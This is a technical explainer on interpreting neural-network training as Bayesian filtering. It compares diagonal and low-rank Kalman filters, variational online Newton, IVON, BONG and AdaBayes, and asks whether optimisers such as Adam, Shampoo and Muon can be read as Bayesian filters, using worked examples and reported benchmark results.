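*Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering with Natural Gradient Gaussian Approximation* (2024) also applies natural gradient descent to filtering, but it optimises the Gaussian itself, searching for the one closest to the updated posterior. Ollivier's gradient acts on the model's weights, and the covariance is a by-product of averaging Fisher matrices. The two results agree on linear models, where one iteration of the 2024 method gives the ordinary Kalman filter. On a nonlinear model, the 2024 method can keep improving its Gaussian on the same example, whereas the EKF takes one linearised step per example.

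### Why the full matrix is unaffordable

Because the two algorithms are equivalent, they also need the same memory and computation. With N weights, each example changes all N² entries of the covariance or Fisher matrix. At four bytes per entry, the matrix for a million weights takes 4 terabytes, or about half that if one uses its symmetry. A billion weights would need a million times as much. Ordinary gradient descent stores N numbers and does work proportional to N.

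Singhal and Wu pointed out that the matrix inverted in the gain formula has the dimension of the network's output, so it does not grow with the number of weights. Most of the computation comes from Pₜ, and a smaller part from Hₜ, which needs a separate backward pass for each output component. Sampling one output from the model reduces these to one pass and changes the precision by a rank-one matrix, the outer product of a single vector with itself. The inverse of the precision is then easy to update, but the update still changes all N² entries.

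Hager and colleagues could use the full matrix because their network is shallow and has few parameters, and they report that keeping all the correlations makes training less sensitive to initialisation than a diagonal approximation. Larger networks need approximations. *Training neural networks using sequential extended Kalman filtering* reviews an early one, the decoupled EKF, which Feldkamp and colleagues introduced to save storage and computation by dropping correlations between groups of weights. Duran-Martin's thesis *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) develops newer ones, such as filters that track only a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, or a low-rank covariance. Each update still multiplies a gradient or an error by a covariance, but the covariance is much smaller, and the estimates no longer match those of the full filter.

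## What is lost when the filter keeps only one variance per weight?

For a million weights, a diagonal posterior stores two million numbers, a mean and a variance for each weight, instead of the trillion entries of a full covariance matrix. It leaves out correlations between weights, so it can't represent cases where the data determine a sum of weights precisely but leave each weight uncertain. How much this matters depends on the rule that turns a correlated Gaussian into an uncorrelated one, and on how the errors build up when a filter applies that rule after every example.

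### Projecting a correlated Gaussian

Suppose the exact posterior over two weights is a Gaussian in which each weight has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.9. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and the precision matrix has rows (5.26, −4.74) and (−4.74, 5.26). Each weight has a marginal variance of 1, which is its uncertainty when the other weight is unknown, and a conditional variance of 1/5.26 = 0.19, which is its uncertainty when the other weight is known.

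A variational update picks the diagonal Gaussian q that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) from q to the exact posterior p. If q has the same mean as p and variances v₁ and v₂, and Λ is the precision matrix of p, then

KL(q‖p) = ½(Λ₁₁v₁ + Λ₂₂v₂ − log v₁ − log v₂) + constant

The derivative with respect to v₁ is zero at v₁ = 1/Λ₁₁, so the variational update keeps the conditional variance, 0.19. The opposite divergence uses the covariance matrix Σ of p instead:

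KL(p‖q) = ½(Σ₁₁/v₁ + Σ₂₂/v₂ + log v₁ + log v₂) + constant

Its minimum is at v₁ = Σ₁₁, the marginal variance, 1. Statisticians call this choice moment matching.

The two answers differ because KL(q‖p) becomes large when q puts probability where p has almost none, while KL(p‖q) becomes large when q leaves out regions where p has probability. Here p is a long, thin ridge along the diagonal where both weights rise together. The variational q fits inside the ridge, and the moment-matching q covers all of it.

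| Quantity | Exact variance | Variational | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |

The variational Gaussian makes the variance of the sum ten times too small, and the moment-matching Gaussian makes the variance of the difference ten times too large.

### Two diagonal Kalman filters

Each projection gives a Kalman filter that linearises the network at the current mean, computes the exact Gaussian update from a diagonal prior, and projects the result back to a diagonal. Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks*, attribute the variational filter to Chang, Murphy and Jones, who derived it in 2022 and called it the variational diagonal EKF. In the same work, they showed that moment matching gives the fully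 decoupled EKF, which Puskorius and Feldkamp had introduced in 1991 by treating every weight as its own group.

The variational filter projects the posterior by keeping the diagonal of its precision matrix. Precisions add, so in a linear model with Gaussian noise, projecting after every example gives the same variances as projecting the full posterior once at the end. Moment matching lacks this property because each projection changes the starting point of the next.

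Suppose two weights each have prior variance 1, and every observation in a stream equals their sum plus noise of variance 1. Under the exact posterior, the variance of the sum shrinks with each observation but the variance of the difference stays the same, so the variance of each weight can never fall below ½.

| Examples | Exact variance of each weight | Variational diagonal EKF | Decoupled EKF |
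|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The decoupled filter's variance for each weight is correct after one example but much too small after ten. Because the filter drops the correlation between the weights, it treats each new measurement of their sum as fresh evidence about each weight.

The missing correlation also affects the means. Before the t-th example, the variational filter gives each weight a variance of 1/t. The sum has a variance of 2/t, so the filter moves its estimate of the sum by a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the error. The exact fraction is 1/(t + ½), about half as much. A step of 2/(t + 2) is a fading-memory schedule, so the filter's prediction effectively uses about half the data, even though the filter has no explicit forgetting. Its estimate of the sum has a third more variance than the exact one. With d redundant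 weights instead of two, the effective memory shrinks to about t/d examples.

### Variational online Newton

Both filters depend on linearisation. A variational update can avoid it by averaging over the Gaussian instead of measuring everything at the mean. For a single weight, let the previous posterior have mean m′ and precision s′, and let the new Gaussian have mean m, variance v and precision s = 1/v. The new Gaussian should minimise

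L = E[ℓ(θ)] + KL(new Gaussian‖previous Gaussian)

where the expectation is over θ drawn from the new Gaussian and ℓ is the loss on the current example. Two identities for Gaussians make the derivatives simple. The derivative of E[ℓ] with respect to the mean is the expected gradient, g, and its derivative with respect to the variance is half the expected curvature, ½c. Adding the derivatives of the KL term gives

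∂L/∂m = g + s′(m − m′)

∂L/∂v = ½(c + s′ − s)

A natural-gradient step of size η on a Gaussian adds 2η·∂L/∂v to the precision and then moves the mean by −η·∂L/∂m divided by the new precision. Starting from the previous posterior, where m = m′ and s = s′, and taking one step with η = 1 gives

s = s′ + c

m = m′ − g/s

Each update adds the expected curvature to the precision and scales the mean's step by the variance. With many weights and a diagonal posterior, each weight follows this rule using its own gradient and diagonal entry of the curvature matrix. The update has the same form as the EKF step θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − Pₜgₜ, except that the gradient g and curvature c are averaged over the Gaussian rather than evaluated at its mean.

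Averaging improves the approximation in the first example of the one-weight logistic model. The exact posterior had mean 0.61 and variance 0.63, while the EKF gave 0.50 for both. Averaging over the prior leaves the gradient at −1 but lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.61, because the logistic curve flattens away from zero. The precision becomes 1.61, which gives a mean and a variance of 0.62. A one-weight model has no correlations to lose, so this improvement comes entirely from replacing linearisation with averaging.

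Khan, Nielsen and colleagues introduced variational online Newton in 2018 as a way to train on a fixed dataset with many small steps. The prior then stays fixed, with mean 0 and precision s₀, and the loss is N times the average loss over N examples. The same natural-gradient rule keeps a running average C of the expected curvature, with

C ← (1 − η)C + ηc

m ← m − η(g + s₀m/N)/(C + s₀/N)

variance = 1/(NC + s₀)

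where g and c now refer to the average loss per example. The factor N appears in the variance from the first step. A run that has processed only ten examples therefore already holds a variance appropriate to N of them, so its Gaussian is an evolving estimate of the final posterior and not the posterior for the data seen so far.

### Vadam and IVON

Estimating the curvature is the computationally demanding part of variational online Newton. One common estimate averages the squared gradients of individual examples, but standard software returns only the average gradient of a minibatch. Shen, Daheim and colleagues report in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) that the extra work doubled the computation in one earlier implementation.

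Vadam, from the same 2018 work by Khan and colleagues, avoids the extra computation by staying within Adam. It runs Adam on weights perturbed by random draws from the current Gaussian, and uses Adam's running average of squared minibatch gradients as the curvature. A minibatch gradient is an average over examples, and its square can be far smaller than the average of the examples' squared gradients. If four examples have gradients 3, −1, −3 and 1, their squares average 5, but the minibatch gradient and its square are both 0. Gradients cancel more in larger minibatches, which lowers the curvature estimate and makes the variances too large.

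Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), the method of Shen and colleagues, estimates curvature from the random perturbation itself. If θ is a draw from the Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the estimate for one weight is

c = gradient at θ × (θ − m)/v

This works because the curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes with θ. For example, the loss ½θ² has curvature 1 everywhere. With m = 1 and v = 0.01, a draw of θ = 1.1 gives 1.1 × 0.1/0.01 = 11, and a draw of 0.9 gives 0.9 × (−0.1)/0.01 = −9. The average is the correct value, 1, but a single draw is extremely noisy, and a negative one could make the variance negative too.

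IVON therefore adds a correction term to the running average. With D = C + s₀/N, which is proportional to the precision, and x = η(c − C)/D, the corrected update multiplies D by 1 + x + ½x². That factor equals ½[(1 + x)² + 1], so a single step can never cut the precision by more than half, however negative the estimate. Because the estimates are noisy, the average also needs to cover many steps. Shen and colleagues recommend keeping a fraction such as 0.99995 of C at each step, which averages over about 20,000 steps.

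Each IVON step needs one gradient, computed at one random draw of the weights, plus a few operations per weight, so it takes nearly the same compute as Adam. Unlike Adam, it divides the gradient by the curvature average without taking a square root.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens, using either IVON or AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. With 773 million weights, the model reached a validation perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. With 125 million weights, it reached 17.9 with IVON and 18.1 with AdamW. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, a network of 26 million weights reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON, 76.6% with SGD and 75.2% with AdamW. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.022 with IVON, 0.038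 with SGD and 0.066 with AdamW.

Some of the gain comes from averaging predictions over 64 draws from the Gaussian. With the mean weights alone, IVON reached 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet, but its calibration error rose to 0.035, close to that of SGD. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, one network trained with IVON had a test loss of 1.28 with the mean weights and 0.91 with averaging, compared with 1.08 for SGD. The variances therefore carry useful information. However, training on the smaller image datasets lasted 200 passes, so these results concern the quality of a final Gaussian and not of a one-pass filter.

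Other researchers now use IVON as a ready-made approximate posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) applies it to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input.

### Adding a few directions back

The correlation in the two-weight example can be stored with one extra column of numbers. The example's precision matrix is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.53 plus the outer product of (2.18, −2.18) with itself. Likewise, one extra column proportional to (1, 1) is enough to store the exact posterior for any number of measurements of a sum.

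LO-FI, the low-rank filter of Chang and colleagues, uses this form for a whole network. The precision matrix is Υ + WWᵀ, where Υ is diagonal and W has one row per weight and L columns. For a new example the filter does the following:

1. It linearises the network at the current mean and appends one column to W for each output. These columns hold the derivatives of the outputs, scaled by the output noise, so WWᵀ grows by exactly the example's Fisher matrix.
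2. It computes the Kalman update of the mean from the enlarged matrix.
3. It applies a singular value decomposition, which re-expresses W as orthogonal columns in order of size, and keeps the L largest.
4. It adds the diagonal of the dropped part to Υ.

The last step keeps every diagonal entry of the precision correct, so truncation loses only correlations. With L = 0, the method reduces to the variational diagonal EKF. The compute per update is proportional to the number of weights times (L + C)², where C is the number of outputs.

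Chang and colleagues tested LO-FI on fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, with a network of 648,010 weights. With L = 10 the filter stores about 7.8 million numbers, compared with 420 billion for a full covariance. Averaged over 100 random trials, LO-FI needed the fewest examples to reach a given test error. SGD and Adam, each revisiting a buffer of ten stored examples, came next, and the diagonal filters and plain online gradient descent were slowest. LO-FI also adapted fastest when the researchers scrambled the pixels every 300 examples, over ten tasks, and when they slowly rotated the images over a stream of 2,000. Raising the rank above about 10 improved accuracy little.

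The full-covariance EKF is feasible for small networks, so we can isolate what is lost by dropping correlations. On the Energy dataset, with 691 training examples and a 501-weight network, the root-mean-square test errors were as follows.

| Method | After 1 pass | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-covariance EKF | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| LO-FI, rank 50 | 1.84 | 0.57 |
| LO-FI, rank 10 | 2.53 | 0.86 |
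| Decoupled EKF | 2.96 | 2.11 |
| SGD with 10 stored examples | 3.18 | 0.60 |
| Variational diagonal EKF | 9.44 | 10.10 |

After one pass, the error falls steadily as the filter keeps more correlations. The variational diagonal EKF is an exception, but it is probably weak evidence about narrow variances. On two other datasets, Boston and Concrete, its error was identical after 1, 10 and 50 passes, which looks like a failure to learn at all. The decoupled filter was also stuck on Wine, where the variational one did better. The two were close on the remaining four datasets. Elsewhere, Chang and colleagues describe the two diagonal filters as similar on Energy, but their own figures contradict this.

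LO-FI isn't the most accurate method on every dataset. L-RVGA, an earlier one-pass method with the same diagonal-plus-low-rank precision, had a lower error on Boston (3.62 against 4.77 at rank 10) but ran about 20 times slower. Chang and colleagues warn that the datasets are small and many error bars overlap.

Even the full-covariance EKF improved threefold between 1 and 50 passes. In a linear model, repeating the data would change the mean only by weakening the prior. Such a large gain suggests that, after one pass, the filter's mean was still far from the peak of the full posterior because of linearisation error, a poor starting point or a strong prior. Dropping correlations adds to this error.

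### One step without the KL term

A variational filter can also iterate on each example until the new Gaussian stops changing, but this is slow. In *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024) take a single natural-gradient step of size 1 from the previous posterior and drop the KL term from the objective. The KL term would keep the new Gaussian close to the previous posterior, but taking only one step from that posterior already limits how far the Gaussian moves.

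Dropping the KL term changes nothing on the first step, because the Gaussian still equals the previous posterior, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. In the variational online Newton derivation, the terms s′(m − m′) and s′ − s both vanish there. So BONG with a Gaussian is the one-step update s = s′ + c, m = m′ − g/s, or its matrix version. The KL term matters only for methods that take further steps on the same example.

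For conjugate models, a single BONG step gives the exact posterior. Suppose the log-likelihood of an observation y is θy − A(θ), plus a term that doesn't depend on θ, and the prior is proportional to exp(χθ − νA(θ)). Bayes' rule adds the exponents, so χ becomes χ + y and ν becomes ν + 1. The expected log-likelihood under the prior is y·E[θ] − E[A(θ)], which is linear in the averages E[θ] and −E[A(θ)], with coefficients y and 1. For this family of priors, the natural gradient with respect to χ and ν is the ordinary gradient with respect to those averages, so BONG also adds y to χ and 1 to ν.

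The running mean is the Gaussian case, with A(θ) = θ²/2 and starting values χ = 0 and ν = 1. After the observations 2, 4 and 3, χ = 9 and ν = 4, which gives the exact posterior mean of 9/4 and variance of 1/4. For a neural network, the expected log-likelihood isn't linear in the averages, so the best variational Gaussian depends on the gradient at the new posterior. The algorithm doesn't have that posterior yet, so BONG uses the gradient at the old one.

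Jones and colleagues show that several earlier filters are versions of BONG. When BONG linearises the network, its full-covariance version is the EKF that matches online natural gradient, its diagonal version is the variational diagonal EKF, and its low-rank version is LO-FI. To find out which parts of the method matter, they compared BONG with three alternatives. One uses ordinary instead of natural gradients, one includes the KL term and takes several steps per example, and one makes both changes.

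The main test trained a convolutional network with 57,722 weights on the first 2,000 images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using rank-10 precision matrices. Averaged over five trials, BONG had the lowest loss on held-out images, and linearised versions beat versions that estimated the averages from 100 random draws. In the one-weight example averaging beat linearisation, but there the average was exact. In a network the random draws add noise, and the sampled versions also used the cruder squared-gradient estimate of curvature. Estimating the true curvature from draws did very badly, even with 1,000 draws.

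A rank-10 approximation beat rank 1, which was generally no better than a diagonal one. In some runs, ranks of 5 to 10 did as well as the full covariance. With ten classes, a linearised update takes, to leading order, about 100 operations per weight for a diagonal approximation and about 400 at rank 10. BONG was the best calibrated, especially after only a few hundred examples.

On the SARCOS robot-arm dataset, with a network of 881 weights, BONG and the one-step version that keeps the KL term were indistinguishable, but only after the researchers had tuned the KL version's learning rate. BONG needs no learning rate, which is useful on a real data stream with no separate validation set. Jones and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on large models.

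*Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-Form Online Learning* (Wagner, Wu and Huber, 2023) avoids gradient descent by treating both the prediction and the weight update as filtering and smoothing problems with closed-form solutions. Chang and colleagues classify the method as a diagonal approximation based on moment matching, which requires approximating the mean and variance of every hidden unit.

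### Good predictions from a wrong posterior

All of these experiments evaluate predictions. Jones and colleagues measured loss on a fixed test set and left one-step-ahead loss to future work. When examples come from one unchanging source, the expected test loss after t examples equals the expected loss on the next example, so the test losses summed over the stream could be compared with the free energy. Chang and colleagues used one-step-ahead loss to tune hyperparameters on changing streams. Neither group compared summed losses with the free energy.

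Good predictions are weak evidence that a Gaussian is close to the true posterior. In the example where the data measure only the sum of two weights, the variational diagonal filter gives each weight a variance of 0.09 after ten examples, while the exact value is 0.52. But its predictive variance for another measurement of the sum, including the noise, is 1.18, close to the exact 1.10, so the filter and the exact posterior would score almost the same on test data from the same source. For a measurement of the difference between the weights, the exact predictive variance is 3, and the filter's is still 1.18.

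In these experiments, Chang and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both found that drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the actual network with them often predicted worse than using the mean weights alone. Predictions improved when they passed the same draws through the linearised network. A likely explanation is that the Gaussian spreads probability over weights that fit the data in the linearised network but not in the actual one, and that the exact posterior would largely exclude those weights.

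Chang and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty helps with decisions. For 8,000 steps, a learner guessed the labels of MNIST images and was told only whether each guess was right. It earned more reward when it chose each guess with weights drawn from the LO-FI posterior than when it used the mean weights and occasionally guessed at random. Sampling weights this way requires variances that are larger where the learner knows less, but they need not match those of the exact posterior.

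## Are SGD and Adam Bayesian filters?

SGD and Adam are the standard methods for training neural networks, and nobody designed either of them as a filter. SGD multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2015, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square, and updates the weight by

θ ← θ − η · ⟨g⟩ / √⟨g²⟩

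where ⟨ ⟩ denotes a running average. With the usual settings, the first average covers about 10 steps and the second about 1,000.

A diagonal filter has a similar form. It multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's variance, which depends on the gradients the filter has already processed. Several researchers have therefore tried to derive Adam, SGD and newer optimisers as Bayesian filters.

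### The square root in Adam

The square root in Adam's update makes it difficult to interpret Adam as a Bayesian filter. A filter adds each example's Fisher information to a weight's precision, and the squared gradient is a common rough estimate of that information. With fading memory, the precision settles at a level proportional to ⟨g²⟩, so the filter divides the gradient by its mean square, whereas Adam divides it by its root mean square. If one weight's gradients are 100 times larger than another's, the filter makes its learning rate 10,000 times smaller, while Adam makes it only 100 times smaller.

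The two rules also respond differently to a change of units. Suppose we multiply a weight by 10 and divide its input by 10, so that the network computes the same function. The weight's gradient becomes 10 times smaller. The filter's step becomes 10 times larger, as it should, but Adam's step stays the same size because the gradient's scale cancels. Adam's learning rate η is therefore a distance in the units of the weight, and anyone deriving Adam as a Bayesian filter has to explain where that distance comes from. Khan and colleagues did not explain it when they derived Vadam from variational online Newton, because they added the square root without deriving it.

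### A moving target for each weight

*Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, 2018) derives the square root from the fact that the other weights are changing too. Suppose the average loss of a two-weight model is ½(w₁² + 1.8w₁w₂ + w₂²). If w₂ is 1, the best value of w₁ is −0.9. If training then moves w₂ to 0.5, the best value of w₁ becomes −0.45. A diagonal filter doesn't track the correlation between the weights, so it can't predict this change. Aitchison treats the change as random drift and builds a separate Kalman filter for each weight. The filter's hidden state, w*, is the best value of that weight given the current values of all the others.

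The observation is the gradient. If the loss has curvature H in the direction of the weight and the current estimate is μ, then

g = H(μ − w*) + noise, with noise variance H

The noise variance equals the curvature because of the Fisher information identity, which holds for a correct model at its best parameters. So each gradient is a noisy measurement of the distance from μ to w*.

Between measurements, w* shrinks slightly towards zero and receives Gaussian noise of variance η². The shrinkage keeps w* from wandering off and gives it a long-run variance σ², which serves as the prior variance. Writing P for the filter's variance, each step has three parts:

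Drift: P⁻ = (1 − η²/(2σ²))² P + η²

Measurement: 1/P = 1/P⁻ + g²

Mean: μ ← μ − P g

The squared gradient g² stands in for the unknown curvature H.

When P is small, the drift adds about η² to it at each step, and the measurement removes about P²⟨g²⟩. P settles when the two are equal, at

P = η / √⟨g²⟩

This is Adam's scaling, and η is the typical distance that w* moves in one step. When gradients are very small, the measurements remove almost nothing, so P rises to its ceiling σ². It then stays constant, as the learning rate does in SGD. A single formula covers both cases:

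1/P = 1/(2σ²) + √(1/(4σ⁴) + ⟨g²⟩/η²)

Fading memory, as in Ollivier's natural-gradient filter, instead adds noise in proportion to the filter's current variance P, about (1 − ρ)P per step for retention factor ρ. Setting this equal to P²⟨g²⟩ gives P = (1 − ρ)/⟨g²⟩, the mean-square form. The table compares the rules for η = σ² = 0.001, roughly Aitchison's settings, and ρ = 0.999.

| Root-mean-square gradient | Fixed noise: variance × 1,000 | Adam: learning rate × 1,000 | Fading memory: variance × 1,000 |
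|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Aitchison named the fixed-noise algorithm AdaBayes. When he trained a 34-layer image network with it, the weights' variances were close to the formula's values. Variances were near the Adam line for weights with large gradients and near a constant for the others.

The derivation of Adam's square root gives every weight the same η, which assumes that every weight's target moves about the same distance per step, whatever its curvature. In the two-weight model, however, the distance that w₁* moves depends on how strongly w₁ is coupled to w₂ compared with its own curvature. If the distance were instead proportional to 1/√H, and so smaller for weights with high curvature, the same balance would give P proportional to 1/H, which is the natural-gradient form again. Aitchison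 chose the simpler drift because the real one is intractable, and he reports no measurements of it.

AdaBayes also departs from the filter in two ways. It averages the gradient over several steps, as Adam does, whereas the filter's mean update uses only the latest gradient. The filter also implies a form of weight decay that is separate from the gradient scaling, as in AdamW, but Aitchison set its strength to 0.00005 per step, about a tenth of what the drift model implies.

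### AdaBayes on CIFAR

The experiments are several years old and used small image datasets with 10 or 100 classes. Aitchison trained ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 networks for at least 200 passes over the data. These are the lowest test errors each method reached, in percent.

| Method | ResNet, 10 classes | DenseNet, 10 classes | ResNet, 100 classes | DenseNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.17 | 5.58 | 22.71 | 21.29 |
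| Adam | 7.11 | 6.69 | 27.59 | 26.64 |
| AdamW | 5.08 | 5.19 | 24.85 | 23.48 |
| AdaBayes | 4.84 | 4.56 | 22.92 | 22.09 |

AdaBayes beat Adam and AdamW in all four settings, but SGD did better than AdaBayes on 100 classes. SGD also had a much lower test loss there, 0.77 against 1.08 on DenseNet, which suggests that AdaBayes made more overconfident errors. Aitchison concluded only that AdaBayes is comparable to other adaptive methods and that SGD often beats all of them. In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer wrote that all the reviewers found the Bayesian interpretation novel, and named insufficient experimental analysis as a major weakness.

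These accuracies show that AdaBayes is a reasonable optimiser, but they don't show whether its variances describe real uncertainty, because each prediction used only the mean weights.

### A few optimiser steps as a prior

One can also start from a filtering problem and solve it with an ordinary optimiser. *Implicit Maximum a Posteriori Filtering via Adaptive Optimization* (Bencomo, Snell and Griffiths, 2023) proposes a filter that stores no covariance. For each new observation, it moves its previous estimate forward using the known dynamics, then takes K optimiser steps on the loss of that observation alone. The maximum a posteriori estimate in the title is the peak of the posterior.

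The filter has no explicit prior, but stopping after a few steps has the same effect, because it keeps the estimate near its starting point. For a single number observed with noise variance R, each gradient step with learning rate r leaves a fraction 1 − r/R of the error. A Kalman filter with prior variance P leaves a fraction R/(P + R). Setting (1 − r/R)^K equal to R/(P + R) gives the implied prior variance:

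P = R · ((1 − r/R)^(−K) − 1)

With R = 1 and r = 0.1, one step implies a prior variance of 0.11, three steps imply 0.37, and ten steps imply 1.87, so taking more steps is equivalent to using a weaker prior. One step with r = ½ implies a prior variance of 1, the same variance that the constant-step running mean has before every observation.

Bencomo and colleagues use a theorem by Santos to extend this to any linear-Gaussian system, with a matrix in place of r. For any covariance, some learning-rate matrix makes K gradient steps reproduce the Kalman update, and any suitable learning-rate matrix implies a covariance. Nonlinear systems have no such formula, and the user tunes the optimiser instead. Bencomo and colleagues report that their filter matched or outperformed classical filters on baseline problems and worked well for adapting a convolutional network's weights as its data changed.

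SGD is a case of this construction, with K = 1 and weights that have no dynamics of their own. For a small learning rate r, the implied prior variance is about r for every weight, with almost no correlations. For a linear model, SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 is then equivalent to a filter that starts every step with a prior variance of about 0.001 per weight, whether on the tenth example or the ten-millionth. Almost any optimiser corresponds to some prior at each step, but only an exact filter uses the previous posterior as that prior, so its prior variance shrinks as data accumulate. SGD instead resets the variance to the same value each time, which requires just enough process noise to cancel the reduction from the last example.

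### Kalman filters that observe the loss

Some recent optimisers run a Kalman filter over the weights themselves. In *KOALA* (2022), the observation is the loss on a minibatch. The filter compares this loss with a target of 1 − η times the current loss, where η is a learning rate. It then corrects the weights in proportion to their covariance. When the uncertainty about the weights is large compared with the noise, this step would reach the target if the loss were linear.

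*KOALA* assumes that all weights have the same variance and no correlations. *KOALA++* (Xia, Davtyan and Favaro, 2025) stores the product of the gradient and the covariance matrix, which takes one number per weight. It then rebuilds the smallest covariance matrix consistent with this product and the last gradient. After 100 passes over the CIFAR-100 training data, a ResNet-50 had an error of 22.1% with KOALA++, 25.1% with SGD and 25.0% with Adam. After 200 passes, the error was 21.4% with KOALA++, 21.0% with a version of the original *KOALA* and 22.1% with SGD.

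KOALA++ uses the equations of an extended Kalman filter with the weights as its state, but the result is far from a posterior given the data. It conditions on a loss value that the learning-rate schedule determines, whereas an exact filter would condition on the labels. Apart from the process noise, its rebuilt covariance also spans at most two directions, so it can't store what thousands of earlier minibatches determined about the weights.

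### Filtering the gradient itself

Parshakova, Gower and Orenstein (2026), in *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening*, apply Bayes' rule to a different unknown. They model each minibatch gradient as a draw from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance change slowly during training, and estimate both from past gradients. For one weight, with estimated mean m, estimated variance v and a memory setting β between 0 and 1, the update is

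v ← βv + β(1 − β)(g − m)²

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

where the first line uses the old m. With β = 0.9, the prior counts as 9 gradients, and the new gradient makes 10. The algorithm then raises the posterior to the power 0.9, which brings the count back to 9. It therefore never holds more than ten minibatches' worth of evidence about the gradient.

The weight then moves by −η·m/√v. Dividing by the standard deviation √v, which statisticians call whitening, gives every weight's gradient the same noise level. Adam differs slightly, since it divides by √(v + m²). Parshakova and colleagues compared the two rules on language models with 124 million and about 350 million weights, and the final losses were almost the same at every learning rate. Bayes' rule gives the estimates m and v but not the whitening step. Parshakova and colleagues describe their justification for that step as mostly empirical.

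The same model leads to a relative of Shampoo, an optimiser that handles each weight matrix as a whole. A layer with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns has a gradient covariance of 16 trillion entries. Shampoo instead stores one matrix for the rows and one for the columns, about 17 million entries in total. Parshakova and colleagues obtain similar matrices by doing the exact Bayesian update and then projecting the covariance onto this restricted form, much as a diagonal filter projects its posterior. On the 124-million-weight model, a version that keeps only the diagonals of the two matrices reached a validation loss of 3.373, compared with 3.444 and 3.494 for two established versions of Shampoo. The version with full matrices was less competitive because of numerical instability.

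Their account of Muon is also a recursive Bayesian update. Muon, which several laboratories have used to train large models, averages the gradients of a weight matrix into a momentum matrix M, then sets all the singular values of M to 1 to get the update direction. In the Bayesian version, each gradient G is an unknown matrix D, whose singular values all equal 1, plus Gaussian noise. The prior density of D is proportional to exp(β/(1 − β)·⟨M, D⟩), where ⟨M, D⟩ is the inner product of M and D. Because every D has the same norm, the likelihood is proportional to exp(⟨G, D⟩). The posterior density is therefore proportional to exp(⟨β/(1 − β)·M + G, D⟩), and β/(1 − β)·M + G is the updated momentum matrix divided by 1 − β. The most probable D is exactly Muon's update direction.

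The same framework suggests whitening the gradient before Muon averages it. On the 124-million-weight model, this lowered the validation loss from 3.336 to 3.329. NorMuon, another variant of Muon that rescales the update afterwards and has no Bayesian derivation, reached 3.327. Parshakova and colleagues note that a Gaussian model of gradients has proved unreasonable for language models.

*Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) explains the same order of operations without a prior or a posterior. It treats momentum as a signal-processing filter that averages away noise before Muon discards the singular values. The Bayesian model also has trouble near an optimum, where the average gradient approaches zero but all of D's singular values still equal 1. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, analyses that regime with Gaussian noise. On average,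 Muon's update is then a scaled gradient step, which SGD with momentum can match. The rest of the update is extra noise, which in Xie's simplified model, at every stable step size, raises the lowest loss Muon can reach.

### What the filters estimate

All these methods use Bayes' rule, but they apply it to different unknowns.

| Method | Unknown quantity | Observation | How it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
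| EKF with a 1/(t + 1) learning rate | All the weights | Labels | It doesn't |
| AdaBayes | Best value of one weight, given the others | Gradient | Fixed process noise |
| Implicit maximum a posteriori filter | State of the system | Latest observation | Prior set by the optimiser |
| KOALA++ | All the weights | Minibatch loss and a target | Fixed process noise |
| Whitening accounts of Adam, Shampoo and Muon | Mean, covariance or direction of the gradient | Gradient | Raises the posterior to the power β |

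The objection that the whitening accounts include no posterior over the network's weights is plainly correct. Parshakova and colleagues themselves distinguish their beliefs about the gradient distribution from the beliefs about the weights used in other methods. Adam could estimate the gradient's variance perfectly and still have no information about how well the data determine each weight.

AdaBayes comes closer, since the unknown it estimates is a weight. But in its Adam regime the effective sample size differs between weights, so it can't be compared with the posterior for any single number of examples. A weight's precision settles at √⟨g²⟩/η, and each minibatch contributes about ⟨g²⟩, so the filter holds about 1/(η√⟨g²⟩) minibatches of evidence about that weight. With η = 0.001, that is 100 minibatches for a weight with a typical gradient of 10 and 1,000 for a weight with a typical gradient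 of 1. Ordinary fading memory, by contrast, gives every weight the same effective sample size.

In the two-weight model, each example adds a precision matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), so after n examples each weight's variance under the full posterior is about 5.26/n. In the Adam regime, the AdaBayes variance is 0.001 for a typical gradient of 1, however long the run. The two variances are equal at about 5,000 examples, but after a million the AdaBayes variance is about 190 times too large.

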